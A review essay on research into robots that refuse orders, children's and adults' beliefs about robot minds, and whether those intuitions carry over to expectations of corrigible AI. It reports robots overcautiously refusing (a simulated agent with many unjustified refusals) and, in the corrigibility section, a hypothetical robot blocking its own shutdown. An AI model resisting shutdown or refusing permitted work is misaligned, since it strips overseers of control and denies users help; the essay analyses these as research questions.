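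Vollmer and colleagues accept that the experimenter may have given the robots authority, but say that the robots still exerted peer pressure. They add that robots outside the laboratory will usually belong to someone too, and may pass on their owners' influence. That is a fair point about the risk to children, since a company could use a robot to sell them things regardless of why they listen to it. But if the children were deferring to the adult, we learn less from the experiment about how they regard robots.

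Many children may have done what they thought the adult wanted, both when they gave way to the robots in Plymouth and when they resisted the doll. In Plymouth, the adult seemed to accept the robots' answers. In the doll experiment, the adult had told the child not to open the box, and the doll was encouraging the child to disobey. Researchers could test this explanation by having the experimenter frown at the robots' wrong answers in one group, leave the room in another, and tell a third that the robots often make mistakes.

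## Adults' judgments of robots and AI that refuse orders

Adults have compared robots that carry out an order with robots that decline it, which the children in these experiments were not asked to do. In *When Robots Say No*, 54 people read ten short stories in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly dangerous in a place such as a hospital, laboratory or warehouse. Most participants were 18 to 24 years old and lived in Ukraine.

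In each story, the robot responded in one of three ways, assigned at random. It did as it was told, refused out of concern that someone might get hurt (an "empathic" refusal), or refused and offered a safer alternative (a "constructive" refusal). When a supervisor asked for an overloaded crate, for example, the constructive robot offered to fetch a dolly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust averaged 2.84 for the robot that complied, 6.11 for the empathic one and 6.20 for the constructive one. Participants thought constructive refusals were the safest responses and empathic refusals the most empathic.

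A gap of more than three points on a seven-point scale is very large. But every order was dangerous, and every refusal was polite and explained, so participants had little reason to prefer obedience. A robot that refused everything, even a request to open a window, would have earned the same high ratings. To find out whether people trust a robot for refusing or for judging danger well, researchers would have to include safe orders and some refusals that are rude or mistaken.

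The researchers then used the ratings to help build a simulation in which software agents learn when to refuse. The simulated person's trust changes after each step roughly like this:

*new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + bonus for a safe outcome − penalty for an accident + bonus for an explained refusal*

In this formula, λ sets how quickly trust fades. The formula has no penalty for refusing a harmless order. One trained agent refused about 19 times per episode, and only 78% of its refusals were justified, yet simulated trust in it averaged 0.98 out of 1. Real people might tire of such a robot quickly. The simulation also includes an unexplained refusal, although the participants never rated one.

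### Reasons for refusing, and what people do next

Danger is only one reason to turn down an order. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, describe five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. The robot knows how to do the task.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its role obliges it to do it for this person.
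5. Doing it would not violate any norm.

Few people would object to a robot that refuses because it doesn't know how to do something. The last two conditions are more controversial, but a robot that ignored them would behave absurdly. It would follow any stranger who told it to, or tear a board from the neighbor's fence because a contractor asked for another plank.

Briggs and colleagues also point out that a refusal often starts a conversation. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", an engineer casually sends a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous part of Mercury, and the robot ends up circling the deposit, caught between obeying and protecting itself. If the robot had objected, the engineer could have told it that lives depended on the selenium, or sent it somewhere safer.

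Two of the same researchers, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, tested whether people take a robot's objections seriously. They asked participants to tell a Nao robot to knock over several towers of soda cans. When participants first saw the robot, it was just finishing building the red tower. It knocked over the other towers on command but protested when told to knock over the red one. If a participant insisted, it kept protesting and eventually acted distressed. After three repeated requests, it gave in.

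Nearly everyone who didn't save the red tower for last sent the robot to a different tower when it protested. Most of those who came back to the red tower tried again, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The effects were similar when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot wasn't humanoid, and when it protested in writing.

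These experiments show that a robot's protest can change what people do, but they don't show that people think the robot was right to protest. Someone may stop because the robot seems pitiful, or because a few cans aren't worth an argument. The robot was also defending its own work. People might be more persuaded by a robot that refused to destroy a child's tower, because it would be appealing to someone else's interests.

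### Tone

A justified refusal can still annoy people. Briggs and colleagues explain this using the concept of "face", the public image that people want to protect. Face includes the wish for approval and the wish to act without interference. A robot that refuses an order on moral grounds threatens both, because it expresses disapproval of what the person wants and gets in the way of it.

Jackson, Wen and Williams, in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether a refusal should be harsher when the request is worse. They showed 58 American adults videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asked a pointed question, such as whether the student was sure about asking this, or rebuked the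 student by saying the request was wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

| Request | Robot asks a pointed question | Robot rebukes the student |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | Harshness about right; liking not reliably changed | Far too harsh; robot less liked |
| A look inside the wallet | Perhaps too mild; liking not reliably changed | Harshness about right; liking not reliably changed |

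There was overwhelming evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint and strong evidence that it made the robot less likable, but only weak evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should choose the gentler response when it is unsure.

The rebuke over the hint is the closest these experiments come to a rude refusal, and it shows that people don't like every robot that refuses. But participants watched someone else get the rebuke, and seeing all four versions probably made the mismatches more obvious. They also saw the student and the robot as near equals. A supervisor lectured by a warehouse robot might react more strongly. The study didn't include a robot that handed over the hint, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one that did.

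A robot could avoid the awkwardness by pretending to agree and then not doing the task. Briggs and colleagues advise against this because it deceives people and could make them distrust the robot once they found out. They are also wary of a robot that merely asks for clarification. In earlier work by Williams and Jackson, such questions seemed to make inappropriate requests more acceptable to listeners. The pointed question about the wallet had no such effect, probably because it didn't suggest that the robot might agree.

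### Refusing for the user's own good

People are much less enthusiastic about refusal when the risk is their own. In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) had 122 people in the Netherlands, Britain and France, in 21 separate groups, discuss a robot that looks after a 78-year-old woman called Marie. The participants were older people, relatives and other informal carers, and professional caregivers.

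Participants considered whether a robot should refuse to fetch Marie a drink unless she goes to the kitchen with it. Marie has leg ulcers and needs to walk, but walking hurts and she is afraid of falling. She has the robot bring her drinks, although her nurse wants her to go with it. Most of the older participants thought Marie should stay in control even if her choices were bad for her. One French participant said of older people's freedom, "If they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Carers and professionals mostly agreed, but made exceptions for people with cognitive impairments, and some professionals also made exceptions for safety.

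In this case, safety was also a reason to obey. Several participants worried that Marie might become dehydrated if the robot refused for too long, and Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to comply. But they also note that always fetching the drink could weaken Marie's ability to get it herself, making her less independent in the long run.

Some older participants thought that someone who had agreed to have such a robot should cooperate with it, even when it nagged. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the user should always be in charge, unless they meant that Marie could commit herself in advance. The teenagers who designed the ScreenLock400 wanted a similar arrangement. Discussions like these can't show how common each view is, and the participants were discussing a robot that had not yet refused them anything.

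An online poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative suggests that adults' judgments also depend on who owns the robot. *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports 325 responses about two patients. Emma, an alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, asks her care robot for alcohol, and Jack, a severely obese man who has had a stroke, asks his for junk food. More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Among those who said the robot should always comply if the patient owned it, almost half said it should never comply if someone else did.

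When the poll asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly. Some of them apparently rejected a distinction that their own earlier answers had made. One respondent suggested a compromise in which the robot would refuse once or twice and then obey, much like the robot with the red tower. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the public.

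### Blame

Unlike trust ratings, which measure what people expect from a robot, blame concerns what it has already done. Most of the 40 college students whom the robot Robovie cheated out of a prize blamed it to some extent. But no one had ordered Robovie to cheat them, so their reaction is weak evidence of how adults judge obedience.

Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) reports three online experiments in which adults read about an emergency in a coal mine. A runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman, a robot or an AI system can save them by doing something that kills one other miner. Participants read that the agent either acted or did nothing, and rated on a slider how much blame the agent deserved. Some saw a drawing of a mechanical-looking robot, and others saw a drawing of a humanoid one.

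The table shows how much more blame people gave for acting than for doing nothing. A negative number means that they blamed inaction more.

| Experiment | Human | Mechanical robot |
|---|---|---|
| First (633 adults), neutral wording | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second (941 adults) | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| Third (423 adults), with pictures | +17.7 | −5.1 |

In the first and third experiments, people blamed the human more for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die, and blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for letting the four die. They judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human. The second and largest experiment didn't reproduce the difference between the human and the mechanical robot. In the third, the difference wasn't significant in the version with pictures (p = 0.08). The paper reports p = 0.031 for the version without pictures, but the printed test statistic gives about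 0.06 on the usual two-sided test.

Malle and Scheutz think the overall pattern is real but small. If so, people may expect a machine-like robot to intervene when it can save more lives, and may blame it for refusing an order to do so. But nobody in the story gave an order, and an order could change people's judgment by giving the robot an excuse. Depending on the experiment, 23% to 36% of participants also rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent.

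People may blame a robot more for obeying a harmful order if they think it could have refused. Briggs and colleagues describe a model by Malle and colleagues in which people blame someone for unintended harm if that person had both the duty and the ability to prevent it. For intended harm, people consider whether the person had good reasons. People who think the robot had no choice may therefore blame only the person who gave the order.

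### When obedience works better

Most of these studies assume that the robot correctly understands the situation. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what happens when it doesn't. In their mathematical model, a person knows what she values and the robot does not. At each step she gives it an order, which it can follow or not. It learns about her values from her orders, but she sometimes makes mistakes, though serious ones are less likely than small ones.

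Suppose she is ordering breakfast. Each option has features, such as its price and taste, and its value to her is the weighted sum of those features. The robot has to estimate the weights. Milli and colleagues measure how much it gains by thinking for itself:

*Δ = average value of what the robot does − average value of what the person ordered*

When the robot obeys, the two values are the same, so Δ can be greater than zero only if the robot sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person can do at least as well as one that always obeys, and that complete obedience is best only if the person never makes a mistake. If a person orders the best breakfast 80% of the time, an obedient robot gets it right 80% of the time, while a robot that has learned her values perfectly also corrects the other 20% of her orders. The more mistakes she makes, the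 more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something important. Suppose it knows about price and taste but not about her nut allergy. She keeps ordering bread that is more expensive and less tasty than the nut loaf, so the robot concludes that she is making mistakes and brings her the nut loaf. An obedient robot would have served her better. In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that also considered irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

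Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few, and they propose a way for it to detect missing ones. If the robot uses one standard method of estimating a person's values and has only a single order as evidence, it should agree with almost any sensible order. So it can obey the first ten orders while checking whether each one, taken alone, makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing features, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues eventually want robots to decide intelligently when to obey, but for now they think robots should err on the side of obedience.

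The argument covers mistaken orders, not malicious ones. The robot's goal is to give its owner what she really wants, so if an adult really wants a child's tower destroyed, the model gives the robot no reason to refuse. The model also values outcomes regardless of who chose them. Many of the people who discussed Marie cared about her right to decide, even badly. A robot that doesn't account for this misses something important about its user, which is another reason for it to obey her.

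### Who has the last word

People can also limit the damage from mistaken refusals by keeping the power to overrule them. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should give reasons when it refuses, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others. The paper is a proposal for engineers and does not study public opinion.

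| Why the machine refuses | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

Users would have to show that they have the authority to overrule the machine, and they would have to accept liability for the result. If the objection was legal or ethical, they would also have to discuss it with the machine. The distinction between danger to the user and danger to others fits what many people said about Marie. She may risk her own health, but a nearby worker hasn't agreed to the risk of being hit by a falling crate.

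The categories are harder to apply than they look in the table. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. According to the table, a user who accepted liability could make it send them, even though phishing harms other people. Slavkovik and colleagues are also inconsistent about danger to the user. Their table allows the user to overrule the machine, but elsewhere they say that a blind person should not be able to make a robot guide dog cross in front of a car running a red light. For the tower robot, the outcome depends on how its makers classify the order. If they classify knocking down a child's tower as merely antisocial, the adult can make the robot do it, but still could not make it hit the child.

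### Refusing a task and resisting correction

A corrigible robot can refuse to touch the tower, as long as it then lets the adult switch it off. Another robot might knock over the tower as ordered but block the adult from reaching the switch so that it can finish the job. The second robot is more obedient about the task but much harder to control.

Overruling a robot's refusal, a power Slavkovik and colleagues discuss, makes the robot do the task, while switching it off only ensures that it does nothing. A company could therefore build a robot that anyone responsible for it can shut down but that nobody can force to hit a child.

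Milli and colleagues' model doesn't by itself make a robot corrigible. If the robot treats "switch off" like any other order, it may ignore it when it thinks the person is mistaken. A robot with a bad model of its owner would be especially likely to make this error, and people would have especially good reason to switch it off. Milli and colleagues cite separate research on making sure that people can interrupt an AI system.

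Corrigibility has drawbacks too. The adult could switch off the robot that refused, reprogram it and send it back to the tower. If the robot allows this, somebody else has to stop people from misusing their power to correct it. The robot also has to know whose corrections to accept. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

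The adults in these studies judged robots that refused tasks, not robots that resisted shutdown. Their high trust in a robot that wouldn't lift a dangerous crate is no evidence that they would trust one that wouldn't let them turn it off. The robot with the red tower gave in when people insisted. In one of the discussions about Marie, a carer expected that a father who disliked the robot's advice would just want it switched off, and seems to have assumed that this would work.

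## Whether childhood intuitions last into adulthood

Adults who trust a robot for refusing a dangerous order may have thought the same way at 8, or they may have changed their minds since. A child who believes that the tower robot feels sad in the cupboard might still think at 30 that robots can be sad. Her belief could also fade until she sees the robot as only a machine, or a reaction she picked up later could replace it, so that a sad-looking robot unsettles her.

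To show that the belief persists, researchers would have to find it in the same person in childhood and again in adulthood. Weaker evidence would be that adults deny the belief when they have time to think but express it when rushed, which would mean that they had learned to overrule it without losing it. If the belief has faded, even rushed adults shouldn't express it. If a new belief has replaced it, the new one should be absent in young children, appear at some later age, and accompany new ideas about what machines are like.

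Experiments that tested both children and adults found large differences in some beliefs and small ones in others. In Reinecke and colleagues' research, adults attributed far less feeling to a robot than children did, but only somewhat less ability to plan and remember. In other experiments, adults distinguished more sharply than children between a robot's freedom and a boy's, didn't go along with robots' wrong answers, and forgave a partner's mistakes more readily than six- and seven-year-olds did.

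Children and adults differ on whether robots have feelings, as we would expect if the childhood intuition faded with age. Their agreement that robots can remember things is harder to interpret, because adults may believe this for reasons that five-year-olds don't have, such as years of using computers.

Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, studied how three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults thought of a robot before and after they met it. The three-year-olds were more likely than the others to attribute biological properties to the robot, though less so after meeting it. The five-year-olds and adults didn't do this at either point. After the meeting, however, the five-year-olds credited the robot with more ability to perceive than before, and the adults credited it with slightly more. Okanda and colleagues call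 this "agentic animism", which means treating something as able to think and perceive while knowing that it is an artifact and not alive.

On this evidence, the belief that robots are biologically alive fades by about age 5, but adults are still ready to credit robots with perception. A single meeting with a robot moved the three-year-olds toward the older participants' view, so part of any apparent age difference may come from familiarity with robots rather than from development.

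### A reaction that appears around age 9

Finding robots creepy is the reaction that children seem most likely to acquire later. Adults tend to like robots more as the robots look more human, until the resemblance is close enough to be unsettling. Researchers call this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Some think it evolved because a nearly human face can look diseased and people avoid illness. Others think that people learn to expect machines to have no thoughts or feelings, and that a very humanlike robot violates this expectation. If the reaction is innate, even three-year-olds should have it.

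Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019), in *Creepiness Creeps In*, tested this with 240 children aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum in Michigan. Each child watched a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Half saw its humanlike face, and the other half saw only the wires and electrical parts at the back, so no child could work out that both views showed the same robot.

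The children said whether the robot was nice or creepy, whether it made them feel weird or happy, and how strongly. They also answered questions about its mind, such as whether it thought for itself and whether it would feel pain if someone pinched it. Nearly all of them then watched a video of Nao and answered again. Brink and colleagues subtracted each child's creepiness score for Nao from the score for Kaspar, to allow for children who find all robots a bit weird.

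The table gives standardized regression coefficients, where zero means no relationship. In the middle column, a positive number means children found the face creepier than the wires. In the last column, a negative number means children who saw more of a mind in the robot found it less creepy.

| Age | Face creepier than wires | Link between mind and creepiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.08 (p = 0.57) | −0.55 (p < 0.001) |
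| 8 | 0.13 (p = 0.11) | not given |
| 9 | 0.18 (p = 0.02) | −0.23 (p = 0.04) |
| 10 | not given | −0.16 (p = 0.21) |
| 16 | 0.55 (p = 0.002) | 0.23 (p = 0.42) |

Younger children found Kaspar creepier than Nao from either side, but they had no special aversion to the human face. They seem to have understood the words "creepy" and "weird", since in a separate check with 20 three-year-olds, 95% correctly picked out a creepy toy and 85% a weird one.

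Age 9 is less of a turning point than it appears. Brink and colleagues modeled the difference between the two views as changing steadily with age, and 9 is the age at which it becomes too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size. With more children, that age might have been 8 or 7. In another experiment, 80 children aged 5 to 10 already disliked very humanlike robots the most, although unlike adults, they didn't avoid them.

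A late start also doesn't prove that children learn the reaction, since adult teeth come in during middle childhood without any learning. The answers about the robot's mind are better evidence for learning, because young children were more comfortable with a robot that seemed to have a mind, and this comfort disappeared at about the age when the aversion to the face emerged. The data don't establish the further claim in Wellman and Brink's essay *Hi, Robot* (2017) that older children, like adults, find a robot creepier the more of a mind it seems to have. The relationship at age 16 was in that direction, but it could easily be due to chance, partly because few participants were that old.

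### Adults who are rushed or distracted

People can learn that an idea is wrong and still be influenced by it. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* (Young and Shtulman, 2020) reviews evidence of this from biology. Preschoolers tend to think that the sun is alive because it moves and that trees are not alive because they stay still. College students make some of the same mistakes when they have to answer quickly, and people with Alzheimer's disease make them even with plenty of time. In earlier work by the same team, a short lesson helped adults judge counterintuitive statements about life and matter as accurately as intuitive ones, though still more slowly.

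Expertise doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, university biology professors under time pressure had more trouble with plants than with animals. They did better than students on living things but had much the same difficulties with non-living things, including moving ones. Robots are non-living things that move, so they might confuse hurried adults too.

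*Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) came closer to testing this with robots. Adults looked at pictures of a robot called iCub and chose between two descriptions of what it was doing. One description might be that iCub understood that a girl wanted the ball, and the other that it tracked her hand movements. In three of the four experiments, participants also had to memorize an easy or hard pattern of black and white squares.

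Participants chose the mental description about 0.2 seconds faster than the mechanical one when they had to remember a hard pattern throughout. With an easy pattern, there was no reliable difference. The effect disappeared when they memorized the pattern after seeing the pictures, but returned, at about 0.4 seconds, when they had to remember it only while looking at the pictures. Spatola and colleagues conclude that people first form an impression of a robot in mental terms and need some effort to replace it with a mechanical one.

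The distraction changed how quickly adults chose far more than what they chose. Distracted adults evidently chose mental descriptions, such as "iCub understood", a little sooner, but the share of these descriptions rose reliably in only one experiment, by about 5 percentage points. A second analysis of that experiment, which combined speed and choice, found no reliable effect.

Studies of how adults judge human actions have had mixed results. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, describe an experiment by Evelyn Rosset in which adults judged more actions to be intentional when they had to answer quickly. They note that time pressure also makes people anxious, which might explain the result. In their own two experiments, 42 and 323 adults judged whether someone had pressed a key deliberately or a mechanism had pulled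 the person's finger down. Participants chose "intentional" about 60% of the time, and remembering a string of digits made no reliable difference.

Even if adults have a strong habit of describing robots in mental terms, it may not come from childhood. Spatola and colleagues tested no children, and adults have their own reasons to talk this way. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (2024) points out that assuming something has goals helps people make sense of unfamiliar behavior. For example, thinking "it wants to get back to its charger" helps an adult predict what a robot vacuum cleaner will do, whatever that adult believed about robots as a child.

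### Following the same children

A few researchers have questioned the same children repeatedly. In *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?*, Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) asked eight- and nine-year-olds on six occasions how humanlike they thought a robot was. The ratings peaked after the first meeting, held steady for a short time and then fell. Some children's ratings stayed moderate to high, while others' stayed low to moderate.

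When a child loses interest in a robot after a few encounters, the decline probably reflects familiarity more than age. Early impressions may also be a poor guide to later ones. In *Robots as social companions?*, Sharan, Peter and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relationship over time between how strongly children felt that a robot was socially present and how much they later came to see it as a companion.

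The longest follow-up covers four years. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) reports follow-up interviews with 19 Toronto-area families who had used Luka, a small robot that reads picture books aloud, when their children were 3 to 6. The children were now 7 to 10 and had outgrown its books, but 18 families still had the robot. Ten children suggested that it had feelings or got lonely, usually with a sheepish laugh. One nine-year-old said, "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone."

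The laugh may mean that the children had stopped believing in Luka's feelings but still liked to talk as if it had them. If so, affection for a robot could outlast the belief that first went with it. But these families had bought the robot themselves, and retrospective interviews can't measure how much a child's beliefs have changed. No published study seems to have asked the same people about robots in childhood and again in adulthood.

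### Age or year of birth

Without such a study, researchers compare children with adults on a single occasion. Suppose they test an 8-year-old and a 30-year-old in 2026. The 30-year-old was about 15 when Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone and 26 when ChatGPT came out. The 8-year-old was about 4 when ChatGPT came out and may not remember a time when machines couldn't hold a conversation. If the 8-year-old thinks robots have feelings and the 30-year-old doesn't, the cause could be age or cohort, meaning when they were born and the technology they grew up with.

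Suppose, as an invented example, that eight-year-olds in 2026 rate a robot's feelings at 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 3, and 30-year-olds rate them at 0.5. Researchers could test the eight-year-olds again in 2048, when they are 30, to see whether their childhood intuitions have lasted.

| Group | 2026 | 2048, if only age matters | 2048, if only birth year matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1996 (aged 30, then 52) | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.5 |
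| Born 2018 (aged 8, then 30) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Born 2040 (aged 8 in 2048) | not yet born | 2.0 | could be anything |

Following the children born in 2018 holds birth year constant as they age, while testing new eight-year-olds in 2048 holds age constant as birth year changes. If the followed children drop to 0.5 by age 30 and the new eight-year-olds score 2.0, the belief fades with age. If the followed children still score 2.0 at 30, the original gap came from when people were born.

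The world will also change for everyone between the two tests. A famous robot accident in 2040 might lower everybody's ratings, and the followed children would then seem to have outgrown their belief. The group born in 1996 provides a check, because their ratings should fall as well. The check isn't perfect, since people may also change between 30 and 52, and the three quantities are tied together:

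*age = year of test − year of birth*

Any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third, so no study design can separate the effects of all three without an extra assumption, such as that beliefs about robots change little after age 30.

The same ambiguity affects the results on creepiness. The 16-year-olds in Michigan were born around 1999 and the four-year-olds around 2011, so the older children may have disliked Kaspar's face because of their age or because they had grown up with fewer talking machines. Researchers could investigate this now by showing the same videos to children in 2026 and comparing their reactions with those of children who were the same age ten years earlier. They could also look for the original participants. Those who were four in 2015 are now about 15, and the nine-year-olds who watched Robovie go into the closet are about 25.

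### Growing up with chatbots

Cohort effects are likely because today's children meet machines that earlier children didn't have. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) notes that young children increasingly encounter chatbots in learning apps and on entertainment platforms. In its experiment, children made up stories with an AI, with a parent, and with both. They rated the AI's ability to know and perceive things relatively high.

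*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* brings together 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025. In these studies, children explained breakdowns in conversation with stories about human behavior. That habit could affect how they understand disobedience, because a child who thinks a silent chatbot is sulking has mistaken a malfunction for a refusal. The count of studies shows that the experience of talking to these chatbots is new, but not how many eight-year-olds have it or how large a cohort effect to expect.

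Researchers disagree about whether experience changes what children believe. In Kühne and colleagues' panel, children who had seen real robots in the media tended to find a robot more humanlike. An older comparison found that children with more exposure to robots thought robots were more intelligent, and linked intelligence less closely to being alive. But neither the interviews about Alexa and Roomba nor Shen's experiment with Momo found a reliable effect of experience with technology. Those two studies compared children of the same generation, most of whom probably had similar devices at home, so they could have missed a difference between children who grew up with talking machines and those who didn't.

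If experience makes machines seem more intelligent, today's children may keep the early beliefs that today's adults apparently lost. Brink and colleagues suggest that the uncanny valley may one day disappear, because children who grow up with humanlike robots may come to expect them to have minds. Other research suggests that more experience with robots is unlikely to remove it.

### From childhood beliefs to expectations of AI

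These studies give little support to the claim that childhood views shape what adults expect of corrigible or autonomous AI. Researchers asked about feelings, choice, creepiness and trust, but didn't ask the same person at two ages whether a machine should let people correct it. Adults' trust in robots that refuse dangerous orders resembles children's approval of people who disobey harmful orders, but a general rule against harm could produce both, even if no childhood beliefs about robots lasted.

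Evidence about shutdown is even scarcer. When Luka's battery ran out, Ethan, a nine-year-old in Toronto, cried "He's dead! We killed him!", and his family has kept the robot charged ever since. His early belief might persist and make him hesitate, as an adult, to switch off an AI that objects. Or he might learn in his teens that a program can object without feeling anything, and come to regard such objections as manipulation.

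Researchers could test whether these intuitions last by asking eight-year-olds whether a robot should let people switch it off, and asking them again at 13, 18 and 25. If the early answers predicted the later ones, that would be evidence that the intuitions persist, but it wouldn't show that the early view shaped the later one. A child who dislikes being told what to do may, for that reason, sympathize with a disobedient robot at 8 and an autonomous AI at 25. Showing influence would require changing the early view in some children, for instance by randomly giving families either a robot that accepts being switched off or one that objects, and then comparing the children's views as adults.
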